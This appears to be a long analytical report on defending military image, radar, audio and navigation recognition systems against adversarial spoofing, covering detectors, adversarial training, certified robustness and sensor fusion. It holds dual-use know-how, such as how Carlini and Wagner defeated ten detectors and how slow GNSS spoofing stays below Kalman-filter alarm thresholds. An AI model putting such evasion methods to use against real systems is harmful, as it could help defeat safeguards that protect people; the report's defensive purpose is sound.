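Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of tampering in the Chinese voice recordings from their speaker-identification test. They used principal-component analysis, which combines many measurements into a few axes along which the data vary most. On a plot of the first two axes, recordings with added static, lower volume or a reduced sampling rate formed clearly separate groups. Recordings altered by the calculated attack were much harder to tell apart from the unaltered ones.

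This is useful to the defender because static and a lower sampling rate harmed speaker identification more than the calculated attack did. But the plot's two axes accounted for only about 35% of the variation, so the calculated attack may still stand out in the rest. The plot also doesn't show detection or false alarm rates. Static and weak signals are common on ordinary radio links, so a detector that flags them would often be flagging a bad connection rather than an attack.

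### When spoofs are rare

The detectors above were tested on sets in which patched pictures were at least as common as clean ones. In the field, spoofs may be rare, which would make any given alarm less likely to be correct. In an invented case, a system receives 10,000 pictures, of which 10 are spoofed. Its detector catches 95% of spoofs and raises a false alarm on 2% of clean pictures.

| | Spoofed | Clean | Total |
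|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |
| Alarms | 9.5 | 199.8 | 209.3 |

Only 9.5 of about 209 alarms, or 4.5%, are real. If half of the 10,000 pictures were spoofed, the same detector would raise 4,750 true alarms and 100 false ones, so 98% of its alarms would be real. A laboratory test with equal numbers of clean and spoofed pictures can therefore make a detector look far more useful than it would be on patrol.

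Catching all 10 spoofs would barely help, because fewer than 5% of the alarms would be real. To make half of them real, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate on clean pictures from 2% to just under 0.1%. At 30 frames a second, 10,000 frames last only five and a half minutes. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the 200 false alarms would probably come in bunches, which software could group into fewer incidents for a person to check.

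The defender rarely knows how common spoofs are. If the enemy starts painting its trucks and 1,000 of the 10,000 pictures contain a spoof, the share of alarms that are real rises to 84% with the same detector. A commander may then learn more from a sudden rise in the number of alarms than from any single alarm.

### What happens after an alarm

The software can mask the suspicious region, refuse to answer, or call a person. An opponent who knows which response to expect can provoke alarms on purpose. The tricks below follow from how each response works and do not come from trials.

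Masking means blanking out the region and running the recognition model on the rest of the picture. Kumar and Agarwal list PatchZero, a 2023 method by Xu and colleagues, as a masking defence. Masking works well if the patch lies beside the vehicle or covers only a small part of it. But the opponent could put a conspicuous pattern over the parts that identify the vehicle, such as a tank's turret. The pattern would not have to fool the recognition model, since the defender's software would remove the turret from the picture.

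Abstaining, or giving no answer when an input looks suspicious, is a sensible response to a decoy because it keeps the system from sending a missile at an inflatable tank. But it can help an opponent who is trying to hide a real target. If a drone skips every suspicious object, the crew of a truck only needs a pattern that looks suspicious, which is easier to make than one that the model classifies as empty road.

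Having a person check each alarm avoids both problems as long as someone has time to look. It also helps against hiding attacks, because reviewers who see only positive detections would never receive the frame with the missed truck. An opponent can respond by laying out cheap patterned sheets until the queue becomes too long. If each check takes 30 seconds, the 209 alarms in the example already take an hour and three quarters. Overworked reviewers may raise the threshold or stop looking.

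Provoking false alarms also has a drawback for the opponent. Zhang and colleagues note that it gives the defender hostile examples for training. Liezenga and colleagues likewise prefer a tool that flags poisoned pictures to one that erases them immediately, because the pictures show what the opponent is trying to do.

### The defeat of ten detectors

A detector may do well only because the attacker does not know it is there. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors from seven papers and defeated them all. Against an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, five made the attack no harder, three made it only slightly harder, and two helped only on simple pictures.

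Their attack treated the detector as part of the model. Suppose a classifier has N labels. They added label N + 1, meaning "adversarial", and arranged the combined scores so that this label won whenever the detector would raise an alarm. They then looked for an altered picture x′ close to the original x by minimising

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′).

The first term measures the size of the change. The second, ℓ(x′), is large until the combined model gives the attacker's chosen wrong label, and the constant c balances the two. Since "adversarial" is now another label the attacker must avoid, a successful image fools both the classifier and the detector.

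One of the detectors, trained on known attacks, caught 98.5% of altered pictures of handwritten digits when the attack was not designed to evade it. The combined attack succeeded every time, with an average change to the picture only about 10% larger. Keeping the detector secret hardly helped. Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy on separate data, calculated the attack on the copy, and still succeeded 98% of the time.

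Other detectors relied on incidental features of the test pictures. One used principal components and separated altered digits from clean ones very well. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the borders of the digit pictures, which are almost always black in the originals and slightly brighter after an attack. The difference disappeared on small colour photographs. Another detector flagged pictures that looked unlikely given the training set, but 80% of the altered colour photographs looked more likely than the originals. RAND's audio plot could mislead in a similar way if the groups separate because of something an attacker can easily change.

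These experiments are almost a decade old and used tiny pictures whose pixels the attackers could alter directly, so they don't show that a detector on a drone would fail as badly against printed patches. But Liezenga and colleagues, like Kumar and Agarwal, tested their detectors on ready-made patches that weren't designed to evade them. Their scores correspond to the easiest of Carlini and Wagner's tests, in which the attacker doesn't know that a detector exists.

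### Tramèr's proof

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting altered inputs is closely related to labeling them correctly. Many researchers had turned to detection because it seemed easier. His proof covers detectors that either label an input or reject it. Such a detector is robust to distance ε at a clean input x if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered input within ε of x.

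From this detector Tramèr builds a classifier that withstands changes up to ε/2 and never rejects anything. Given an altered input x̂ within ε/2 of x, it works in two steps:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that input.

The search can always find an accepted input, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Any other accepted input x′ that the search finds also has the right label. The distance from x to x′ is at most the distance from x to x̂ plus the distance from x̂ to x′, which is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε, and the detector never accepts an input with a wrong label within ε of x.

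The proof gives a way to check claims about detectors. In 2019, for example, Miller and colleagues claimed 75% robust accuracy for their detector against changes of size 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of size 1.45, where the best known classifier reached only 30%. Tramèr found that the claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers far better than any known at the time, though none of the papers reported such an advance. He thinks it more likely that the detectors were weaker than claimed, mainly because most of their developers had tested them only against fixed attacks.

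The proof doesn't rule out useful detectors. Searching all the inputs around x̂ is impractical for a neural network, so a fast, robust detector could exist even if nobody can build an equally fast classifier. Tramèr is sceptical, because robustness seems to depend more on the amount of training data than on computing power. The proof also allows a detector to withstand changes twice as large as a classifier can. Results for methods with certified robustness fit this pattern. On the same small colour photographs, one classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% against changes of up to 4/255 of the brightness range, and one detector had 37% against changes of up to twice that size.

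The proof does not cover patches. Researchers usually measure a patch by the number of adjoining pixels it covers, and the proof's step of adding two distances fails for this measure. If one small patch changes the top left corner of a picture and another changes the bottom right, no single small patch covers both changes. Tramèr left open whether a similar result holds for patches.

Tramèr's definition also counts every rejection of an altered input as a success for the defender. But a rejection may be a success for the crew of a truck hiding from a drone, so a detector can be robust by this definition and still let the truck through.

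Finally, the proof concerns the worst possible input within the limit. A detector that fails against that input can still reliably catch a particular pattern, so the proof is consistent with the 99% that Kumar and Agarwal measured on familiar patches. A detector trained on one enemy pattern could at least force the enemy to repaint its vehicles to avoid detection.

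## Making the model harder to fool

Besides adding a spoof detector, developers can change the recognition model itself so that it gives the right label even when the picture contains a spoof. The simplest way is to collect pictures of the spoof, label them correctly and train the model on them.

### Retraining on a known spoof

Zhang and colleagues did this in their SAR simulation. Retraining raised the model's score on vehicles with corner reflectors from 32% to 56%, compared with 57% without reflectors. The score was mean average precision, which counts a detection as correct only if the model puts the box in the right place and correctly identifies which of ten types the vehicle is. The researchers placed the simulated reflectors, each one foot (30 centimetres) wide, at the centre of the vehicles. Reflectors at random places in the scene had no effect.

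Retraining almost completely fixed the problem, but the result applies only to this spoof. The researchers did not test larger reflectors, which they expect could cover a scene completely. Retraining could not help in that case, because the picture would no longer contain the vehicle's own return.

Retraining also has to wait until someone notices the spoof. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a fix takes days to weeks and a software update takes hours, but they say the time needed to notice an attack varies widely and depends partly on luck. They argue that an enemy can use an attack only once if the defender discovers it. A hiding attack may go unnoticed for much longer.

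### Poisoned retraining data

An enemy who expects the defender to retrain the model can try to influence the result, because the new training pictures show the enemy's own vehicles. The two examples below follow from how retraining works and do not come from trials.

If a drone's owner saves time by using the model's own answers as labels, every striped truck the model missed enters the training set labeled "nothing of interest", and retraining reinforces the error.

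Correct labels don't remove the risk either. If stripes appear only on military trucks for a month, the retrained model may treat stripes as strong evidence of a truck. The enemy can then repaint its trucks green and put the stripes on sheds and plywood frames.

The owner can reduce both risks by having people label the new pictures, mixing in older pictures of plain trucks, and testing the retrained model on a fixed set that the enemy could not influence. A patch finder such as AutoDetect would help less than usual because the owner is collecting pictures of spoofs on purpose, so the tool might flag most of them, whether or not the enemy meant them to end up in the training set.

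### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developers don't wait for the enemy's next spoof. Their software calculates new attacks on the model throughout training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the goal in one formula:

min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, x is a training picture and y is its correct label. The loss L measures how wrong the model's answer is, and S is the set of changes δ that the developers assume an attacker can make. The inner maximum is the largest loss an attacker can cause on one picture using those changes. E is the average of this loss over all pictures, and training adjusts the weights to make that average as small as possible.

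Mądry and colleagues applied the formula to CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour pictures of ten kinds of object. They let the attacker change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. For a picture of a truck, one training round works as follows:

1. The software adds a small random change to the picture, within the limit of 8 levels.
2. It computes for each pixel whether a higher or lower value would increase the loss, and moves the pixel 2 levels in that direction.
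3. It moves any pixel that is now more than 8 levels from its original value back to the limit. It carries out steps 2 and 3 seven times in all.
4. It keeps the label "truck" and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered picture.

When the same truck comes up again, the weights have changed, so the software calculates a new attack. The same formula can describe RAND's retraining, but there the set S contains only one change, the reflector at the centre of the vehicle.

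Training a model on too narrow a range of attacks can fail badly. Mądry and colleagues trained networks on altered pictures, each calculated in one large step, and the networks adapted to the few kinds of picture this produced. When the limit on how much a picture could be altered was large, these networks had no resistance to an attack that used several smaller steps. An army that retrains its model on one spoof at a time risks the same result.

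The network trained with the seven-step method labelled 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training. Under the strongest attack in the main test, it labelled only 45.8% correctly.

### What hardening costs

Each of the seven attack steps takes about as much calculation as an ordinary training step, so this training needs roughly eight times the computing. The finished model runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same size, which matters on a small drone. But Mądry and colleagues found that hardening requires a larger network. Some of their small networks gave every picture the same label.

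*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured the loss of accuracy across 186 hardened models from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attack methods. The last column of the table compares hardened models with ordinarily trained ones of exactly the same design.

| Pictures and limit per pixel | Most robust model, unaltered pictures | Same model under attack | Average accuracy lost through hardening |
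|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object), 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds), 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

The newest models in the ranking date from 2024. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that an add-on to a small hardened network raised its accuracy under attack by 4.99%, again with a modest loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures.

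Whether hardening is worth the lost accuracy on unaltered pictures depends on how often attacks occur. The average hardened ImageNet model in Bunzel's study correctly labelled 73.1% of unaltered pictures and 46.7% of attacked ones. An ordinary model of the same design would correctly label about 81.6% of unaltered pictures. If it got every attacked picture wrong, hardening would produce more correct answers overall only when attackers altered more than about 15% of the pictures. A commander might still prefer the hardened model at a lower attack rate if the attacked pictures mattered most.

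These scores also depend on the limit. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small network trained against a multi-step attack correctly labelled 47% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures at the lowest of four limits and 11% at the highest. On CIFAR-100, the network labelled 4% correctly at the highest limit after multi-step training, and 0% after training with a method that needs less computation.

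All these figures concern slight changes to every pixel. A painted pattern makes large changes to part of the picture, so a high rank on RobustBench doesn't show that a model would recognise a striped truck. Developers could fill the set S with patches or paint schemes instead, but they would first have to guess which ones the enemy might use.

### Defences that only blocked the calculation

A defence can look strong only because it was tested against a weak attack. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Seven worked mainly by making it harder to calculate which pictures would fool the model, for example by adding a random step or one with abrupt jumps, but such pictures still existed. The researchers replaced these steps with smooth approximations or averaged over the randomness, and defeated six of the seven defences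 completely and one partly. The other two of the nine used adversarial training.

Developers then began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, but these tests were often not enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 defences whose developers had attempted such tests, by designing an attack for the particular weakness of each one.

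AutoAttack, also from 2020, gave researchers a common minimum test that the defence's developers don't need to tune. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), AutoAttack's creators retested more than 50 defended models and found that published scores were often more than ten percentage points too high. AutoAttack is still the standard test behind RobustBench (*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, 2026), so recent scores are more comparable than those of 2018. But even adversarial training can accidentally disrupt the attacker's calculation. *Auto-ART* cites later work that found this problem in TRADES, a widely used variant, under certain settings. A fixed set of attacks also cannot replace an attack designed for a particular defence.

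### Certified robustness through noise

Even a strong test shows only that the attacks used in it failed. Certified robustness rules out every attack within a stated limit, including attacks nobody has invented yet. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved such a guarantee for a method that works with any image classifier.

The system makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each copy and runs the classifier on all of them. Its answer is the most common label. Let σ be the strength of the noise, p_A the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. No change smaller than R can alter the system's answer, where

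R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

The guarantee holds because an attacker's change shifts all the noisy copies by the same small amount, so most of them still look like copies the original picture could have produced. Cohen and colleagues calculated how far a shift of a given size can lower a label's probability in the worst case. In the example, a change of size 0.3 can lower the probability of the label "truck" from 90% to no less than 75%. The change must reach 0.64 before the probability can fall to 50%, where another label could win.

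The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.64 covers a change of about 163 levels out of 255 to one pixel, or of 5 levels to each of 1,000 pixels. A patch 50 pixels square that changes every pixel by 100 levels has a size of nearly 20, about 30 times the radius.

The noise also makes ordinary pictures harder to recognise. In one setting, Cohen and colleagues' system labelled 67% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly, and for 49% it could guarantee that the label would stay correct under any alteration within a radius of 0.5. Stronger noise extended the guarantee to a radius of 3, but only for 12% of pictures, and accuracy on unaltered pictures fell to 44%.

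Each certificate needed 100,000 noisy copies and took 110 seconds on 2019 hardware, with at most a 0.1% chance of a wrong guarantee. A system that needs only the answer can use fewer copies. With 100 copies, the system took 0.15 seconds but abstained on 12% of ordinary pictures because no label had a clear enough lead. An attacker can also force it to abstain with a change slightly smaller than R, and abstention may be enough for a hiding attack.

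### Masking out patches

*PatchCleanser* (2021), by Xiang and colleagues, provides a guarantee against patches up to a size the defender assumes, wherever the patch is and whatever it looks like. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) calls it the state of the art among certified patch defences for pictures with a single label.

The system moves a square mask across the picture in regular steps, so that at least one position covers the whole patch. For patches up to p pixels wide and steps of s pixels, the mask has to be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide, as *PatchCURE* (2023) explains. Suppose the picture is 224 pixels square, the largest patch is 32 pixels wide and the step is 33 pixels. The mask is then 64 pixels wide and needs six positions across and six down, 36 in all. The system goes through two rounds:

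1. It runs the classifier on 36 copies of the picture, each with the mask in a different position. If all the copies get the same label, it uses that label.
2. If some copies disagree with the majority, it adds a second mask to each of them, in every position in turn. If a copy keeps its label under every second mask, the system uses that label. If no copy does, it uses the majority label.

In one of the 36 copies, the first mask hides the whole patch. A second mask then covers only ordinary parts of the picture, so the label should not change. In a copy with a wrong label, the patch is at least partly visible, and one of the second masks will hide it and restore the correct label, so the system rejects the wrong one.

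This argument holds only if the classifier recognises the object with any two masks in place. Developers can check this on a clean test picture by trying all 630 pairs of masks. According to *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), the share of test pictures that pass is a lower bound on accuracy under any patch attack within the size limit.

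Small targets are a problem for this method. If a truck is only 40 pixels long in a drone's picture, a 64-pixel mask can hide it completely. The classifier then receives a picture of an empty road, and the original picture fails the check. Smaller steps allow a smaller mask, but at a step of one pixel the mask would still be 32 pixels wide and would need more than 37,000 positions.

### Why neither guarantee covers a new decoy

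Smoothing and masking guarantee that a limited change will not alter the label, but not that the label was right in the first place. An inflatable tank is a new object in the scene, not a slight alteration to a picture of an empty field. If the classifier mistakes it for a real one, it may give the same label to nearly all the noisy or masked copies, and the system may certify the wrong answer.

The guarantee also doesn't cover changes outside the stated limit, though the model might still give the right label. Stripes over a whole truck far exceed the smoothing radius and are too wide for the masks. Two patches at opposite ends of a vehicle would also fall outside the guarantee in the example above, because no single mask covers both.

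As described here, both methods also give one label to a whole picture, whereas a drone has to find several objects in a wide scene. *PatchDEMUX* extends masking to pictures with several labels.

### Secrecy, spare models and scrambled pixels

The defender can also try to keep the model secret. In RAND's test, the classifier was right 73% of the time without an attack. Under attack, complete secrecy preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also tried attacks with three levels of knowledge between white-box and black-box. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) calls these "grey-box" attacks.

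| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Weights, design and training data (white-box) | 8% |
| Design and training data | 10% |
| Design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| None of these (black-box) | 18% |

Keeping the weights secret preserved only two percentage points of accuracy by itself. When the attacker's training pictures were also blurred to imitate a different sensor, accuracy in the black-box case rose to 20%. Zhang and colleagues still advise the Department of Defense to protect its weights and training data, since every missing piece of information makes an attack slower and more expensive.

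Keeping a model secret may protect it more if it has been hardened. Mądry and colleagues' hardened network was right 50% of the time when they calculated a seven-step attack directly on it, 64% when they used a separately hardened copy, and 86% when they used a copy with ordinary training. Without any attack, it was right 87% of the time. An attacker who doesn't know that the model is hardened may therefore achieve very little. But adversarial training is a standard defence, so a competent attacker would probably harden the copy too.

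Zhang and colleagues also tested spare models. The defender divides the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each and puts one into service. If the enemy steals that model, the defender replaces it with a spare, and the enemy is back to a black-box attack. But each model learns from less data. Under a black-box attack, three models each trained on a third of the data were right only 10% to 12% of the time, compared with 18% for one model trained on all of it.

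The single model would fall to 8% after a theft, so an immediate replacement gains two to four percentage points. Before a theft, the defender gives up six to eight points. By these figures, spares help overall only if the enemy has a stolen copy for more than about 60% to 80% of the time the model is under attack. Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend spares only when a white-box attack is very likely.

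Another option is to scramble each picture before the model processes it, for example by shuffling the pixels in a secret order. Zhang and colleagues report that this made attacks much less effective, even when the attacker knew a lot about the model, but they don't say by how much. Shuffling also breaks up the edges and shapes that a convolutional network relies on. The classifier's accuracy was originally 73% and fell by 20% with shuffling, to about 53% if they meant percentage points or 58% if they meant a fifth of the original accuracy.

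The protection lasts only as long as the pixel order stays secret. An enemy who recovers a crashed drone may find both the model and the order in its memory. The defender would then have to choose a new order and retrain the model for every drone still in use.

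## Checking one sensor against another

Sensor fusion works best against spoofing when the sensors measure different things. A thin layer of ink on a steel truck changes the visible light that an ordinary camera records, but it hardly affects a SAR image, which depends mainly on an object's shape and material. Signals intelligence collects radio transmissions, which don't depend on the truck's colour. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect a printed patch to fail against SAR and signals intelligence, but they inferred this from how the sensors work and did not test it.

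A second sensor doesn't always detect anything. Signals intelligence can't intercept transmissions from a crew that keeps radio silence, and a SAR aircraft may pass over a road an hour after a drone did. The fusion software also has to work out which reports refer to the same object before it can compare them.

### Three sensors and a vote

In a hypothetical system, a camera, a radar and a radio receiver each miss a target 10% of the time. The system follows a majority rule, reporting a target only when at least two sensors detect it. If the sensors' errors are independent, the system misses the target in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of cases.

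Suppose that a common cause fools all three sensors 5% of the time, for example because the crew parks in a tunnel with the radio off. The rest of the time, each sensor still misses 10% of targets independently. The majority rule then misses 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028 = 7.7% of targets. Each sensor's miss rate has risen only from 10% to 14.5%, but the majority rule's miss rate has nearly tripled from 2.8%.

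The table adds two other rules and an independent false-alarm rate of 5% per sensor.

| The system reports a target if | Misses, independent errors | Misses, with the common cause | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| any one sensor does | 0.1% | 5.1% | 14.3% |
| at least two do | 2.8% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| all three do | 27.1% | 30.7% | 0.01% |

No rule is best against both hiding and decoys. If a patch always hides the truck from the camera, the majority rule needs both other sensors to detect the truck, so it misses 19% of targets, while accepting any one report misses only 1%. If the enemy instead sets out a decoy that always fools the camera, accepting any one report fails every time, while the majority rule fails only when another sensor also raises a false alarm, which happens in almost 10% of cases.

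A commander can use different rules for different decisions. One sensor's report might be enough to send a drone for a second look, while a strike might require reports from two or three sensors.

### Weighting the sensors

Unlike a vote, a weighted combination accounts for each sensor's reliability, using how much more likely its report is with a target than without one. In the example, a detection is 18 times as likely with a target (90% against 5%), and silence is 9.5 times as likely without one (95% against 10%). If only the radar reports a target, the combined ratio is 18 / (9.5 × 9.5) = 0.2, or five to one against a target.

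Suppose the owner learns that the enemy has new patches that make the camera miss half of all trucks. The camera is then only 1.9 times as likely to report nothing when there is no target as when there is one, and the combined ratio rises to 18 / (9.5 × 1.9), or about 1. The system could request another look instead of dismissing the radar's report. However, multiplying the ratios assumes that the sensors' errors are independent. If the errors had a common cause, the result would look more certain than it is.

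Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, developed a way to update such weights automatically. Their system combines reports from vehicles and fixed sensors in a city, some of which an attacker may control. The system compares each source's reports with what that source should have detected from its position, allowing for anything that blocks its view. A source whose reports don't fit receives a lower trust score and has less influence on the result.

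Hallyburton and Pajic tested the system in a driving simulator against attacks that added, removed or shifted objects. The system eliminated 94% of the error the attacks caused in the combined picture and identified compromised sources with nearly 90% accuracy. The US Navy and Air Force research offices helped fund the work.

Other systems leave the weighting to a neural network that merges data from the sensors before it reports any object. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five camera–radar systems on recorded road scenes. They altered the data from one sensor at a time, using blur and lens distortion for the camera. Moderate changes to the camera images severely degraded object detection and distance estimates, even though the radar data was intact. Changes to the radar data did less harm. The researchers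 attribute the difference to the networks' strong dependence on detailed camera images. Adding a radar therefore doesn't guarantee that a system can work without reliable camera data.

*SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on vehicles, cites more favourable evidence from benchmarks in which fusion made systems more robust against attacks on a single sensor. But it warns that adaptive attacks can still bias the combined estimate.

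### Keeping a history

Zhang and colleagues recommend that fusion software keep a record of nearby objects, much as a multi-hypothesis tracker does. Each new detection could be a known object, a new object or a false alarm. The tracker keeps several of these explanations, each with a probability, and drops those that later detections contradict.

If a drone detects a truck moving at 50 km/h and then loses it for five seconds, the truck will probably be about 70 metres further along the road. A weak detection there is therefore more credible than one in an empty field. The tracking software should match detections by position and movement, even if the label changes.

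Zhang and colleagues use a road accident to illustrate the danger of discarding this history. On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian who was walking her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car had cameras, radar and LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. According to RAND's account of the official investigation, the software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before impact. Each change erased her tracking history. When the software identified her correctly, it had too little history to predict that she would cross the car's path.

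The accident shows that different sensors can fail together on an unusual object. Two of the three sensors failed to detect the pedestrian correctly, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that a majority vote can fail in such a case. No attacker was involved, so the accident is not evidence of how well spoofing works.

They also infer that Uber's software was not fusing the data but relied on individual sensors as detections appeared. The accident therefore shows what can happen without proper fusion but doesn't test a well-designed system. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its label changes. RAND says the investigators reported that this version would have prevented the collision.

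An enemy could exploit a similar flaw with a pattern that only makes the label switch between "truck", "shed" and "other". A good history would prevent this, but a patient attacker can also create a false history. Hallyburton and Pajic note that trackers filter out false objects that move implausibly, so an attacker has to give a false object a realistic path. They say the usual methods for confirming a track cope well with natural errors but provide minimal security.

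### Time, scale and context

Some consistency checks need only one camera. In a project for DARPA's GARD programme, Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology set out to improve object detection through "spatial, temporal and semantic coherence" in pictures and video (Intel, 2020). Broadly, spatial coherence concerns how things are arranged, such as wheels beneath a truck's body. Temporal coherence means that a truck should not vanish from an open road between two frames. Semantic coherence concerns what belongs in a scene, so a submarine in a wheat field should raise suspicion. Intel's announcement describes the project's aims but gives no results.

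Checks over time can reveal a hiding attack that starts or stops working while the drone is filming, but they don't help if the pattern hides the truck the whole time. Context can expose a badly placed decoy, but a successfully hidden truck leaves what looks like an ordinary empty road. A strict context check can even help the enemy, who can hide a real tank in a supermarket car park if the software rejects tanks there as implausible.

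Comparing answers at several image scales can also expose a patch, but running a separate model for each scale may take too much computing power. In that case, Zhang and colleagues recommend a single model that recognises targets at the smallest possible size. A drone can then stay further away, and the enemy needs a larger patch.

They suggest a similar approach for intercepted speech, where reducing the sampling rate did the most damage in their test. The defender could train the speaker-identification model on recordings at many sampling rates, or convert every recording to the lowest rate before analysis. They did not report testing either idea.

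### Checking satellite navigation

A drone can also check its satellite receiver against its inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. A false radio signal does not affect these sensors, but their errors accumulate, so the drone needs regular corrections from GNSS (global navigation satellite systems such as GPS). A Kalman filter, the standard software for combining the two, works roughly as follows:

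1. It predicts the drone's position from the last estimate and the inertial measurements.
2. It subtracts the prediction from the position that the satellite receiver reports. The difference ν is called the innovation.
3. It divides ν by its expected spread, √(P + R), where P is the variance of the prediction and R that of the satellite position.
4. If the result exceeds a threshold, it rejects the satellite position. Otherwise it moves its estimate towards that position by Kν, where K = P/(P + R).

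The survey *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026) describes using the innovation, the difference between a measurement and the filter's prediction, to detect spoofing on smartphones. In an invented example for a drone, the variance of the prediction (P) is 9 m² and the variance of the satellite measurement (R) is 16 m², so the expected spread of the innovation is √(9 + 16) = 5 metres. With a threshold of five times that spread, the filter rejects any satellite position more than 25 metres from the prediction, so it would reject a sudden false jump of 30 metres.

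Now suppose the attacker shifts the false position by only 10 centimetres a second and the receiver reports once a second. After each report, the filter moves its estimate towards the false position, which makes its next prediction wrong too. In this simple model, the innovation settles at 0.1/K, or about 0.28 metres, far below the 25-metre limit. After five minutes, the false position is 30 metres from the true one, and the filter has accepted every report.

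Slow spoofing still biases every innovation in the same direction. A monitor can find this bias by averaging many innovations, but that takes time when the measurements are noisy. In the example, the monitor would have to average about 2,900 reports before the bias reached three times the remaining random error. That would take nearly 50 minutes, by which time the false position would be about 290 metres off. Halving the noise would cut the time to a quarter.

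### Tests on simulated drones

Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, tested slow spoofing in simulations that included real autopilot software. The autopilot's built-in check raised no alarm, but a separate monitor that analysed the sequence of innovations detected the attack in all 20 runs at every tested speed, from 2 to 20 centimetres a second. The monitor also raised a false alarm in one of ten runs without an attack, though ten runs are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well. Park and Yoo ran the monitor after the simulated flights and used no transmitter or physical drones. They cite earlier field demonstrations in which attackers took control of a flying vehicle by GPS spoofing.

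Drones in a swarm can also measure the distances between them and compare these with the distances implied by their satellite-navigation positions. This can expose a false signal that affects one drone, but not a signal that shifts the whole swarm equally. If zᵢ and zⱼ are the reported positions of two drones, adding the same error c to both leaves their difference unchanged: (zᵢ + c) − (zⱼ + c) = zᵢ − zⱼ. When Park and Yoo reproduced one published swarm check, it detected such a shift only 1.7% of the time, although its false-alarm rate was set at 5%.

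To detect the shift, at least one drone needs a position reference that doesn't depend on satellites, such as a radio beacon or a camera that recognises landmarks. Park and Yoo call this an anchor. An anchor can drift too, and the detector has to tolerate that drift. If the anchor drifts at up to γ metres a second during a flight of T seconds, normal drift can reach γT. In the worst case, it goes in the same direction as the spoofing and conceals another γT. For spoofing at speed v that starts at time tₛ, detection therefore requires

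v(T − tₛ) > 2γT.

If the attack starts a quarter of the way through the flight, the spoofing speed v has to exceed about 2.67 times the anchor's drift rate γ to be detected. In simulation, the measured limit was about 2.66γ plus 1.3 centimetres a second for random noise. If the anchor drifts at 1 centimetre a second, steady spoofing at less than about 4 centimetres a second would therefore go undetected. An attacker who started slowly and sped up later could delay detection further.

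An anchor also helps the swarm recover its true position. Park and Yoo combined the anchors with the measured distances between drones to locate the drones that lacked anchors. The median error was 0.39 metres, while the satellite positions were about 10 metres off. In one test, visual navigation was accurate to about 6 centimetres within an area of roughly 4 metres, but its position estimate diverged outside that area.

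In experiments reported in *SSD* (2025), a false signal of the same size disturbed the drone's estimated position more during turns and other non-linear movement than in straight flight. A test that uses only straight flights may therefore underestimate the effect.

A larger swarm can also check whether the signals come from a nearby transmitter instead of distant satellites. In *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026), the evidence for spoofing grew with about the fourth power of the swarm's size. A 300-metre swarm provided about 123 times as much evidence as a 90-metre one. These results also come from simulation, and the evidence was weaker when the satellites were clustered high in the sky.

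### One spoof for several sensors

Research on self-driving cars has shown that one object can fool two types of sensor at once. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a 3D-printed object from 2021 that fooled cameras and LiDAR together, and a 2024 study that used one object against cameras, LiDAR and radar. The 2021 object was already an exception when Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that calculated attacks were limited to one type of sensor.

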